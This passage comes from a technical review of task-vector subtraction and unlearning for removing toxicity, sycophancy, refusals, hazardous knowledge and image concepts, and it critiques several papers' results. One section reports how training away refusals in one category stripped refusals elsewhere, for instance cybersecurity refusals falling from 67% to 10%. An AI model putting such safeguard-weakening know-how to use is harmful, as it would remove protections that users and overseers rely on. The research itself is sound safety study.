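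The drop affected only the newly learned mathematical ability. Projecting out the entire update would restore the aligned model and its original 47% in mathematics, and MMLU stayed steady in the two models the team checked. The experiment shows how hard it is to filter a mixed update, which is a different problem from subtracting a trait without harming the model's existing abilities.

In the third experiment, the team used Mode Subspace Overlap to compare the main directions of the updates. The harmful update overlapped most with the useful one. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since both change how safely the model behaves. Part of the overlap between the harmful and useful updates may come from their shared origin, because the team made both by training the same aligned model for one pass with the same settings, whereas the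 alignment update came from the developer. But in the version with safety-tuned models, the team made all the updates, and the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, which is also not the pair one would expect if safety had its own subspace.

The last experiment compared the models' activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics prompts.

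Two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate, so this overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and harmless ones produce (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet the first number alone separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that other researchers have found single directions that strongly affect refusal in a given model. They claim only that such directions do not amount to a stable subspace that encodes safety and nothing else.

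The results held when the team used a different method of safety training and when they edited one layer at a time. But the results cover only linear subspaces derived from particular updates, and none of the four experiments subtracts a harmful task vector from a model. They are therefore compatible with the success of the training-free vectors. Even if a direction serves many purposes, a small step along it can suppress one trait without measurably harming arithmetic.

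### Recognising harm after removing it

A safety edit seems most likely to damage abilities such as recognising toxic text, which MMLU and arithmetic don't measure. No published work appears to test that ability after weight subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues used perplexity as the control for their toxicity edit, and Damirchi and colleagues used reasoning and general knowledge for theirs. Newer methods have the same gap. For example, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports fluency and MMLU.

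The nearest evidence again comes from changes to the training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at both writing and identifying it. Filtering out low-quality text also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, but caused it to write more of it. The two abilities can therefore change in opposite directions, so these results don't settle how subtracting toxicity from a model's weights would affect its ability to identify toxic text.

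Perin and colleagues come closest to testing a related judgement after an edit. When they subtracted evil from Llama with a training-free vector, its score on a test of moral choices rose from 50.1% to 55.5%. The test measures which action the model favours, but a model could favour good actions without being able to explain what is wrong with a bad one.

### Sycophancy and the ability to accept a correction

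A model that resists flattery should still change its mind when a user is right. Perin and colleagues did not test this, but Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested it for other methods in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four language models a question and then replied as a user. If the model's first answer was right, the user disagreed without giving a reason, and the model should have kept its answer. If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note with the correct information, and the model should have changed its answer.

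Training the models to withstand pressure with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept evidence under at least one of two phrasings. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both behaviours.

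Giving in to pressure and accepting evidence also seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the 50 most important neurons for one behaviour were also among the top 50 for the other. The directions in which pressure and evidence moved the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. This similarity may overstate the overlap, because the team measured both directions against a conversation with no second message, so both include the effect of receiving any reply. A neutral reply would have been a better baseline.

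The damage was avoidable despite the sharing. After training on examples of both behaviours, Llama gave in to pressure 26.4 points less often than before on the fact-checking dataset and accepted evidence slightly more often. Plain subtraction has no equivalent of the second set of examples, so it may well do worse, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Refusals

Editing a model's safety behaviour could make it refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones. Hazra and colleagues report that their full method reduces needless refusals, but it also steers the model's activations, so the result does not isolate the effect of subtraction.

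Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) show in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing one category of request, as a company might want for a specialised product, can also reduce its refusals in other categories. They trained models with negative preference optimization and measured refusals in six other categories. When they targeted a general "safety" category in Mistral-7B, refusals there fell from 94% to 37%. Refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 10%, a larger proportional drop than in the targeted category, and refusals in a category on bias fell from 97% to 40%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%.

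Training on examples of proper refusals from the affected categories brought cybersecurity back to 70% but bias only to 57%. The model's representation of the safety category also overlapped with those of all the others, which fits the wide spread of the damage. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments covered just two targeted categories and two models.

### Defensive knowledge

Knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a defender too. A vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist both need to know how viruses spread. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) measured this overlap in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The region of the model's activations that contained 90% of the questions about hazardous biology also contained 43% of ordinary virology questions.

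They then tested two unlearning methods other than negation by asking the model to write its own answers. RMU lowered correct answers on hazardous biology from 42.7% to 8.4%, and on ordinary virology from 34.3% to 24.7%. Negative preference optimization lowered them to 2.5% and 5.4%, so it removed nearly all the ordinary virology along with the hazardous biology. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of safety in six scientific fields, similarly found that RMU's apparent safety gains came mainly from worse performance in biology.

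Multiple-choice scores showed less damage. After RMU, average accuracy across MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 72.7%. Yet in the written test, 13.8% of the model's answers to hazardous questions still contained usable details, even though most of those answers were wrong.

Lee and colleagues prefer to leave hazardous knowledge in the model and train the model to refuse dangerous questions. Across 24 runs, models that kept more of this knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. If that holds more widely, removing dangerous knowledge could also weaken a model's ability to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. General virology questions are only a rough stand-in for defensive work such as vaccine design or repairing insecure software. No one appears to have published a measurement of how well a model does either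 task after subtracting a task vector for hazardous knowledge.

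## Attempts to subtract only what belongs to the target

Most of the edits described so far subtract a whole task vector, including any changes that useful abilities depend on. Several teams have tried to spare those changes. Some sort the contents of a finished task vector and subtract only part of it, while others alter the fine-tuning to produce a vector with less interference.

To sort a vector is to write it as a sum, τ = τ_shared + τ_own, and to edit the model with

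θ_edited = θ − λτ_own

Sparing τ_shared works well if it causes the damage and contributes nothing to the target. If it also carries some of the target, sparing it leaves that part in the model. The engineer can compensate by raising λ, but this increases the damage from τ_own. Suppose removal grows in proportion to λ and τ_shared accounts for a fraction s of it. To remove as much of the target as subtracting the whole vector would, the engineer needs a coefficient of λ/(1 − s), which under the quadratic formula multiplies the damage from τ_own by 1/(1 − s)². With s = 0.5, the coefficient doubles and the damage quadruples. Sparing τ_shared is then worthwhile only if τ_own did less than a quarter of the whole vector's damage at the original coefficient.

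### Splitting the vector by direction

Damirchi and colleagues compare the target's task vector with other task vectors for the same model. In each layer, their algorithm has five steps:

1. For each task vector, compute the matrix P that projects onto the column space of its update.
2. Multiply these matrices together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the product, and count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85.
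4. Project the target's update onto the shared directions to get its shared part.
5. Take the shared part away from the update, and subtract what is left, the unique part, from the model.

If a direction lies in the column space of every update, all the projections leave it unchanged, so it has an eigenvalue of 1. If it lies outside the column space of one of the updates, the projection for that update shrinks it.

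In the earlier example of a layer with three outputs, A's update can change outputs 1 and 2, and B's can change outputs 1 and 3. The method would subtract only A's change to output 2, which has little effect if the unwanted behaviour depends mainly on output 1. A column space also shows only which outputs an update changes, not which inputs trigger the change. If two updates change the same single output in response to different inputs, the method therefore treats both as entirely shared and subtracts nothing, even where plain subtraction would be harmless.

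The main test used Llama-2-7B. The team fine-tuned one copy on toxic text from the ToxiGen dataset and another on toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts. They then removed whatever each toxic vector shared with other versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and general instructions, among other things. The main text counts seven of these other models, but the appendix lists ten. The controls were arithmetic (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions in several languages (TydiQA). The team subtracted the unique part of each toxic vector separately, so each has its own row.

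| Edit | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| Whole task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
| Unique part of the ToxiGen vector | 32.1 | – | 14.9 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| Unique part of the RealToxicityPrompts vector | – | 5.9 | 14.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 48.1 |

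The paper describes the ToxiGen result as a 47% reduction, but the score fell by 47 points, or 59% of its original value. Mean retention on the controls was 88% after subtracting the whole vector and 95% to 97% after subtracting only the unique part. Subtracting the unique part also removed more toxicity, so the comparison favours the split. However, the comparison depends on how well the team chose the coefficient for the whole vector, and subtracting that vector barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen. None of the controls tests an ability closely related to toxicity, such as recognising insults.

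With a threshold of 0.8, the method classed more directions as shared and spared them. Control scores stayed stable even at coefficients between 4.5 and 5, but more of the toxicity remained. When the threshold was too high, the method treated shared directions as unique, and control scores fell sharply as λ increased. The team chose 0.85 as a compromise.

What counts as shared also depends on which task vectors are in the pool. Damirchi and colleagues found the best balance with all the models in the pool and the worst control scores with only two, and they conclude that a larger pool isolates toxicity better. But a larger pool also removes more of the toxic vector, and subtracting a shorter vector does less damage at any given λ, which could also explain the result. Plotting control scores against toxicity instead of λ would distinguish these explanations. The pool also includes chat models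 without the usual safety restrictions, and anything harmful that they share with the toxic vector would stay in the edited model.

The same paper's experiments with digits suggest that a split can leave little to subtract. For handwritten digits and house numbers, the unique parts were smaller than the shared part. Adding the shared part to CLIP improved its reading of traffic signs more than adding either whole vector did, while the unique parts had no meaningful effect. An engineer who wanted to remove handwritten digits but keep house numbers would probably find most of the digit recognition in the shared part, which has to stay. When the team compared house numbers with traffic signs instead, the unique part of the house-number vector still improved accuracy on handwritten digits, so unique directions need not be specific to one ability. The shared part may be even larger for broad traits,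 since Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace that served safety alone.

The split needs no training data or activations, but it needs other task vectors for exactly the same model, and it cannot use abilities from pretraining, which have no task vector. The paper does not describe a rule for ignoring weak directions, but the split needs one, because after full fine-tuning every direction could otherwise count as shared, leaving nothing to subtract.

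### Keeping the changes that several copies agree on

Some of the changes in a task vector depend on accidents of training, such as the learning rate. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, try to filter these out by fine-tuning 10 to 30 copies on the same target with different training settings. They keep an entry of the task vector only if its sign is the same in every copy, average the kept entries, and set the rest to zero:

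τ_merged = (1/n) Σ τ_k ⊙ m

where m is 1 for weights on which all n copies agree and 0 elsewhere. If three copies change a weight by +0.02, +0.03 and +0.04, the merged vector keeps +0.03. If they change it by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.01, the merged vector leaves that weight alone.

Merging the vectors from 30 copies of CLIP fine-tuned on cars produced a vector that changed only 9.7% of the model's weights. The vector from a single copy changes about 52% of the weights rather than all of them, because part of the model stays frozen during fine-tuning. Merging therefore filtered out about four-fifths of the changes.

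The team repeated the standard CLIP test, with eight targets and ImageNet as the control. For the smallest model, the merged vector reduced average target accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single copy and 22.5% for a plain average of all copies. ImageNet accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points among the three, so the comparison is at roughly equal retention. The gain was modest but consistent across seven collections of copies with different training settings, where the merged vector beat the best single copy by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

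Adding the vectors to CLIP gave stronger evidence of selectivity than subtracting them. The best single car vector raised accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 86.6% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. The merged vector raised accuracy on cars to 87.1% and lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 61.7%.

Some of the discarded changes also contributed to the target. When Kim and colleagues subtracted only the entries whose signs differed between copies, accuracy on cars fell from 59.6% to 40.2%, with accuracy on ImageNet, the control, at 60.2%. Subtracting only the entries with consistent signs lowered cars accuracy to 27.4%, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The disagreeing entries were therefore less efficient, producing a drop on cars about 60% as large.

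The filter has a more basic limit, because every copy learns the same target. Agreement between copies suggests that a change helps with the target, but it doesn't show whether another ability uses the same weight. If recognising cars and recognising trucks both depend on a weight, all 30 copies may change it in the same direction, and the filter will keep that change.

Another of the team's experiments does test adjacent abilities, by making a small classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. After the edit, the classifier recognised 0.8% of the forgotten class and 81.8% of the test pictures. A model retrained without the class scored 92.5% on the same test. The test must exclude the forgotten class, since a model that fails on one class in ten could not otherwise score above 90%. The edit therefore left accuracy on the other nine classes almost 11 points below the retrained model's.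 The best single vector did slightly worse on those classes, at 80.6%, but removed slightly more of the target. Averaging out the incidental effects of training seems to have done little to protect abilities close to the target.

Fine-tuning 10 to 30 copies takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues argue that engineers already make that many while searching for good training settings, and that merging them saves time later because only one vector needs a coefficient, λ. Testing 20 values of λ on each of 30 copies takes 600 tests, compared with 20 for the merged vector. Merging only five copies was not always enough. On cars, it gave a slightly worse result than the best single copy from the full set.

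### Sparing the layers that follow instructions

A chat model has to follow instructions whatever the topic, and a careless subtraction can disturb that ability. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, try to protect it by leaving whole layers out of the edit. They need three versions of a model: the base model before it learned to follow instructions, the instruction-following model made from it, and a copy of the latter fine-tuned on the target. They compute two differences from the base model:

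τ_instr = θ_instruct − θ_base

τ_comp = θ_ft − θ_base

The method measures the cosine between these two vectors in each layer. A high cosine is supposed to mean that the layer mainly serves instruction-following. The method then takes the ordinary task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_instruct, sets it to zero in every layer where the cosine is 0.95 or more, and subtracts the rest. Other versions keep all layers but give more weight to those with lower cosines.

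The cosine is a questionable guide because τ_comp is τ_instr + τ. If τ is much shorter than τ_instr in some layer, adding it barely changes the direction of τ_instr, and the cosine stays close to 1 whichever way τ points. For example, if τ is perpendicular to τ_instr and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), which exceeds 0.95 whenever r is below about 0.33. The method would drop such a layer even though its change has no component along the instruction vector. The rule may therefore work partly by discarding small changes, much as trimming does. Hazra and colleagues also got better results when they subtracted only the largest entries of a harmful vector.

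To test removal, Chen and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to refuse fewer harmful requests and subtracted its vector from five related models for Traditional Chinese, Japanese, German, Russian and Thai. GPT-4 rated the answers to 330 harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5. In German the average fell from 3.60 to 2.57, which contradicts the paper's statement that it fell below 2 in every language. Scores on exams and reading tests in each language stayed close to the original. The method subtracted only about 10% of the layer vectors (counting each weight matrix or similar block as a layer), yet it lowered harmfulness more than plain subtraction. However, the team used a coefficient of λ = 1 for their method and 0.8 for plain subtraction, which may explain part of the difference.

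Smaller models fared less well. The labels on the paper's results for three Qwen models appear to be transposed. With the labels corrected, harmfulness in the model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 2.82 to 1.10, while perplexity, a broad control, rose 14%, from 12.2 to 13.9. In the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity rose 17%, from 10.6 to 12.4.

Leaving these layers unchanged can also leave the target in place. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same training that teaches it to follow instructions, so τ_instr contains both. Fine-tuning that removes refusals may partly reverse this training. If τ in some layer points exactly opposite to τ_instr and is half as long, the cosine is still 1, and the method leaves the layer out even though subtracting τ there would have strengthened refusals.

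The two teams' results agree that the more specific changes tend to lie in later layers. Chen and colleagues found the lowest cosines mostly after layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Kim and colleagues found that their copies of CLIP agreed more often in later layers. An engineer could start with those layers, but an adjacent ability may use the same weights even there.

### Training a vector to interfere less

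After fine-tuning, an engineer can only choose which of the weight changes to subtract. Changing the fine-tuning itself gives more freedom, because the fine-tuned copy may be able to learn the target through weights that other abilities depend on less.

Liu, Yin and colleagues do this with a penalty called OrthoReg. For each layer's update ΔW, they add to the training loss

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²_F

The penalty is zero when the columns of the update are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. It uses no data from other tasks. Its developers argue that updates with this structure tend to be perpendicular to the updates for other tasks, and they measured lower cosines between task vectors after using the penalty.

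They tested it with four ways of fine-tuning CLIP: ordinary, linearised, limited to the attention layers (which control how parts of the input affect one another), and limited to LoRA corrections in those layers. Each cell shows average accuracy on the eight targets, then accuracy on ImageNet, with λ chosen to keep at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy. Before editing, ViT-B/32 scored 47.7 / 66.7 and ViT-L/14 scored 64.5 / 77.4.

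| Fine-tuning | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 with penalty | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 / 63.9 | 18.6 / 64.1 | 18.1 / 74.4 | 16.3 / 75.4 |
| Linearised | 11.5 / 64.0 | 11.4 / 64.1 | 8.4 / 74.4 | 8.4 / 74.9 |
| Attention only | 19.4 / 64.9 | 15.7 / 64.2 | 24.9 / 76.4 | 14.7 / 75.4 |
| LoRA in attention | 20.1 / 64.5 | 19.2 / 64.4 | 22.2 / 75.8 | 13.9 / 74.5 |

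On the smaller model, tuning only the attention layers removed more of the target than ordinary fine-tuning and did less damage. On the larger one, it did less damage but also removed less of the target. The penalty's largest gain was 10 points, with attention-only tuning on ViT-L/14, but the edits with and without the penalty did not retain the same ImageNet accuracy. The model edited without the penalty kept 98.7% of its ImageNet accuracy, so a stronger edit would still have been within the limit. The gain with ordinary fine-tuning is more convincing because the penalty also left ImageNet accuracy slightly higher.

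It is less clear that perpendicular vectors are the reason. The penalty also pulls every column towards a fixed length, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the lengths from the effect of the angles. Perpendicular vectors can still interfere, as in the model with two weights, and making the vectors exactly perpendicular did not fix the robot policies that had several skills subtracted.

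A penalty can instead target interference directly by using the Jacobian criterion, as Yoshida and colleagues did with τJp. Their method needs inputs from the controls throughout training. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, replace those inputs with a summary that someone can compute once and share. The summary comes from the matrix A introduced earlier, for which τᵀAτ is the average squared change in a linearised model's outputs on the control. This matrix contains everything the penalty needs to know about the control's data, but it has a row and a column for every weight. For a single layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that already makes about 348 billion entries. The team ignores connections between layers and approximates each layer's block as

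A_layer ≈ K_out ⊗ K_in

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K_in describes the layer's typical inputs, and K_out describes how strongly the model's final output responds to each of the layer's outputs. Together the two matrices have about 1.2 million entries.

The table gives the team's negation results for CLIP, again with at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy preserved. It includes TaLoS, which fine-tunes only weights that can change with relatively little effect on the outputs for any of the tasks.

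| Fine-tuning method | Target, ViT-B/32 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 (%) | Target, ViT-L/14 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.4 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary | 20.4 | 60.5 | 18.1 | 72.4 |
| TaLoS | 11.0 | 60.7 | 10.7 | 73.6 |
| Linearised | 9.3 | 60.5 | 7.5 | 72.1 |
| Linearised with τJp penalty | 6.7 | 60.8 | 3.7 | 73.0 |
| Linearised with curvature penalty | 3.4 | 62.4 | 3.5 | 72.6 |

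On the smaller model, the curvature penalty gave the strongest removal and the highest ImageNet accuracy, with 98.6% retention. On the larger model, it roughly matched τJp. These are the best negation results of any method in this section, but Porrello and colleagues appear to have computed the penalty's matrix on ImageNet, which was also the control in the test. As with τJp, the test therefore measured damage only to an ability named in advance, not to the neighbours of the eight targets.

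The edited model's target accuracy of 3.4% is slightly below chance, which hints that the model still has some information about the right answers and avoids them. Random guessing would average about 4.7%, with 10% on each of the three ten-class tasks and much less on the others. The penalty encourages the copy to learn the target by a route that other tasks do not use, so subtracting that route may suppress the model's answers without erasing what they originally depended on. Brief retraining would test this, as it did for the robot policy that quickly relearned to open a drawer.

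Computing the summary matrices for all eight tasks, with 128 examples from each, took about four minutes. Training took roughly a third as long as with τJp, and the penalty raised peak memory use for linearised fine-tuning from 11.5 to 12.9 gigabytes. Storage could be a problem for large language models, because the matrices grow with the square of a layer's width. For a medium-sized CLIP model they took up about 550 megabytes. Compressing them to about 70 megabytes lowered accuracy in a merging test by about one point.

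### Removing a side effect from a steering vector

Activation steering offers a simpler setting in which to ask whether a side effect can be separated from the intended one. It leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector s to a layer's activations while the model runs. Suppose that s produces the desired change in behaviour but also has a side effect, and that the engineer can find a direction d, of length 1, associated with the side effect. One way to find it is to compare average activations on examples with and without the side effect. The corrected vector is

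s′ = s − (s · d)d

For s = (3, 4) and d = (0, 1), the correction gives s′ = (3, 0). If s′ still produces the desired behaviour without the side effect, the two were separable in that model and layer, even though the original vector caused both.

Shared parts are a problem here too, because the correction removes more of the vector when s and d are more closely aligned. If the cosine between them is c, the corrected vector keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 80% for a cosine of 0.6 but only 31% for a cosine of 0.95. The part it loses may be the part that produced the desired behaviour. Even a successful correction would be only indirect evidence about task vectors, since steering shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input.

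When Perin and colleagues subtracted an evil vector from Qwen's weights, the model lost arithmetic ability, and subtracting a hallucination vector restored much of it. This is some direct evidence that side effects can be partly separable in weight space too.

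## Whether shared structure sets a hard limit

Subtracting a second vector restored much of Qwen's lost arithmetic ability, so engineers can sometimes undo a side effect. Some researchers argue that in other cases the damage is unavoidable because the target and the control share structure. This claim has three possible meanings, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Three kinds of limit

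Let s_A be a model's score on the target and s_B its score on a control. Removal is clean if s_A ends at or below some level a while s_B stays at or above some level b.

- A *method limit* means that no coefficient λ gives clean removal when an engineer subtracts a particular task vector.
- A *model limit* means that no permitted edit of this model gives clean removal.
- A *task limit* means that no model at all has s_A ≤ a and s_B ≥ b, however its developer trained it.

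A model limit depends on which edits are permitted. An edit that can change every weight by any amount can turn a model into any other model of the same architecture, so without a restriction, a model limit would be the same as a task limit for that architecture. In practice, the restriction comes from what the engineer lacks, such as training data, computing time or knowledge of which weights to change.

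A task limit implies the other two limits, but a method limit implies neither of the others. For example, Li and colleagues' theorem on aligned tasks concerns the coefficients for one fixed direction, so it supports only a method limit.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods using only the trained model and the examples to forget cannot, in general, meet a strict formal standard of unlearning and also keep useful performance. Plain negation is one such method. The proof uses several training sets that all contain the same examples to forget, so those examples don't reveal what the model should keep. The limit doesn't apply to a model that has stored its whole training set, because the method could recover the examples to keep from the model. It also doesn't apply if the engineer already has those examples.

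### An impossibility theorem for image models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the paper that introduced the overlap coefficient κ, makes the most explicit case for a model limit. In it, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the disturbance that erasing a concept causes in a diffusion model:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

All activations in the proof come from one layer at one step of the denoising process. The symbols have these meanings:

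- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model draws the target.
- γ is an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average.
- κ is the share of the target's activation region that also belongs to other concepts, after enlarging every region by a radius ρ.
- L limits how sharply the pictures depend on the activations. Moving an activation by a distance r changes the probability of drawing any given concept by at most Lr.

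Suppose the target concept is "horse". A prompt that always produced a horse must now do so with probability at most ε. This probability falls by at least 1 − ε, so the prompt's activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.

The proof also assumes that every prompt whose activation lies in the horse region moves at least this far, even if the prompt asks for a donkey. It further assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap. The average movement across all prompts about other concepts is then at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

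Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by varying prompts and measuring how the activations and pictures changed. With ε = 0.05, the minimum movement is 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The average movement on other prompts must then be at least 4.4 for horse, which has an estimated κ of 0.81, and at least 1.5 for castle, which has a κ of 0.27. If κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero.

This limit would be specific to each model, because κ depends on the network. Castle's estimated κ is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later model.

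### What thirteen methods achieved

Wang and colleagues also erased five concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen published methods. A classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. The erasure score is the share of pictures from prompts naming the target that the classifier labelled as something else. Neighbour preservation is mean retention on related concepts, such as donkey and mare for horse. The table gives averages over the five targets, or over four for SAeUron, which could not erase castle.

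| Method | How it changes the model | Target erased (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against prompts that bring the target back | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| RECE | Weight edit by formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against prompts that bring the target back | 98.5 | 71.5 |
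| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | Filtering of the prompt during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SEOT | Change to the encoded prompt | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| UCE | Weight edit by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| SAeUron | Removal of selected features during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |

None of the methods erased more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of neighbour performance. TRUST came close, and would have passed if the preservation threshold had been 75%. CPE erased almost exactly as much as STEREO but preserved four times as much neighbour performance, so overlap between the target and its neighbours cannot account for most of STEREO's damage.

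Three combinations of method and target succeeded, which the averages don't show. On castle, SEOT erased 98.0% and preserved 98.2%, and AdvUnlearn erased 100% and preserved 83.1%. On snake, one of five targets the team added later, ESD erased 97.9% and preserved 81.3%. Castle and snake are the two targets with the lowest overlap. The team found no success on any target with a κ of 0.52 or more, but they report results for individual targets from only seven of the thirteen methods, and from only four on the added targets.

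Damage also tended to increase with overlap. The next table shows how well three methods preserved neighbours and, for two of them, how far the edit moved the neighbours' activations on average.

| Target | κ | AdvUnlearn, preserved (%) | STEREO, preserved (%) | STEREO, distance moved | ESD, preserved (%) | ESD, distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 83.10 | 31.96 | 75.9 | 83.03 | 128.4 |
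| Cat | 0.77 | 72.40 | 27.60 | 234.2 | 87.35 | 194.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 71.42 | 14.71 | 233.4 | 81.12 | 213.6 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 67.37 | 13.75 | 240.9 | 58.02 | 221.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 63.05 | 1.81 | 257.0 | 93.51 | 235.4 |

STEREO's neighbour preservation fell from 31.96% for castle to 1.81% for dog. AdvUnlearn's also fell steadily, and since it erased at least 96% of every target, differences in how much it erased do not explain the trend. ESD preserved the most on dog, the target with the most overlap, but it erased only 75% of dogs. On the five added targets, average preservation over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

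A concept can also be fragile for reasons other than overlap. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that bell cotes and oboes, which the original model already generated poorly, were sensitive to the erasure of any concept.

A more serious problem is that all five of dog's neighbours are themselves dogs (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever). A model that can't draw dogs should fail on all of them, so STEREO's 1.81% is close to what complete removal requires. ESD's 93.51% means the model still draws labradors and beagles, which most people would call a failure to remove dogs. Drawing dogs and drawing labradors count as separate abilities in this test only because the classifier gives each picture one label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog. Snake's seven neighbours are also all snakes, so one of the three successes is a model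 that seldom produces a picture labelled "snake" but can still draw a cobra.

These cases do have a task limit, but it follows from the meaning of the words and would hold for any network. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test for horse. Donkeys alone cover 0.41 of the horse region and zebras 0.30, so horse does overlap with other animals, but that overlap may be well below the 0.81 that includes mares and stallions.

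### Testing the premises

According to the theorem, erasing horses must disturb prompts about other things. But the premise about displacement already applies to any such prompt whose activation lies in the horse region. For example, a donkey prompt in that region that never produced a horse meets the erasure standard before the edit, so only the premise requires its activation to move.

Wang and colleagues support the premise with measurements of six methods for erasing the concept "horse". TRUST, for example, moved activations by 15.8 on horse prompts, 8.8 on prompts about related animals and 3.1 on unrelated prompts. This is good evidence that existing methods disturb related concepts, but it doesn't establish that every possible method must.

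Enlarging the regions weakens the argument further. A prompt in the enlarged horse region may be up to ρ away from any activation that produced a horse. The proof extends the same minimum movement to such prompts "by continuity", but continuity alone does not preserve its size. If a prompt's activation is a distance r from one that always produced a horse, the smoothness premise implies only that the original model drew a horse with a probability of at least 1 − Lr. Reducing this to ε requires a movement of at least

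(1 − ε)/L − r

With the estimated L and ε = 0.05, the minimum is 5.5 when r = 0, falls to 2.5 when r = 3, and reaches zero when r = 5.5.

The proof also uses κ, which is a share of the target's region, as the share of prompts about other concepts that fall in the overlap. If the concepts are the 65 in the classifier's vocabulary, horse's seven neighbours account for 7 of the other 64, or 11% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues report negligible overlap with concepts that are not neighbours, so at most about 11% of the prompts can fall in the overlap, compared with the 81% that the proof uses. The minimum average movement would then be about 0.6 instead of 4.4. Averaging over neighbours alone, as the experiments do, would raise that share, but the share still need not equal κ.

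A large movement in activations does not imply a lost ability, because L limits how much a movement can change the pictures but sets no minimum change. On dog, ESD moved the neighbours' activations nearly as far as STEREO did (235 compared with 257), yet it preserved 94% of neighbour performance while STEREO preserved 2%. On castle, STEREO moved them less than ESD did but caused far more damage. A bound on γ therefore does not bound collateral damage as measured by lower scores.

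An edit can also act outside the measured layer. A filter that checked finished pictures and withheld any that showed a horse would satisfy the erasure standard without moving any activation in the network. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by applying the theorem only to edits that move the target's activations. They also left SEOT out of one set of measurements because its effect did not show up at the layer they measured, yet SEOT had the best result on castle.

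Wang and colleagues answer several other objections. A single layer does not determine the picture, so they treat L as a property of the whole network. However, they estimated L only by comparing prompts within the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one. Their estimates of κ for horse and castle did not change when they searched more widely or more narrowly for neighbours. The classifier recognised 97% of the targets in a labelled sample.

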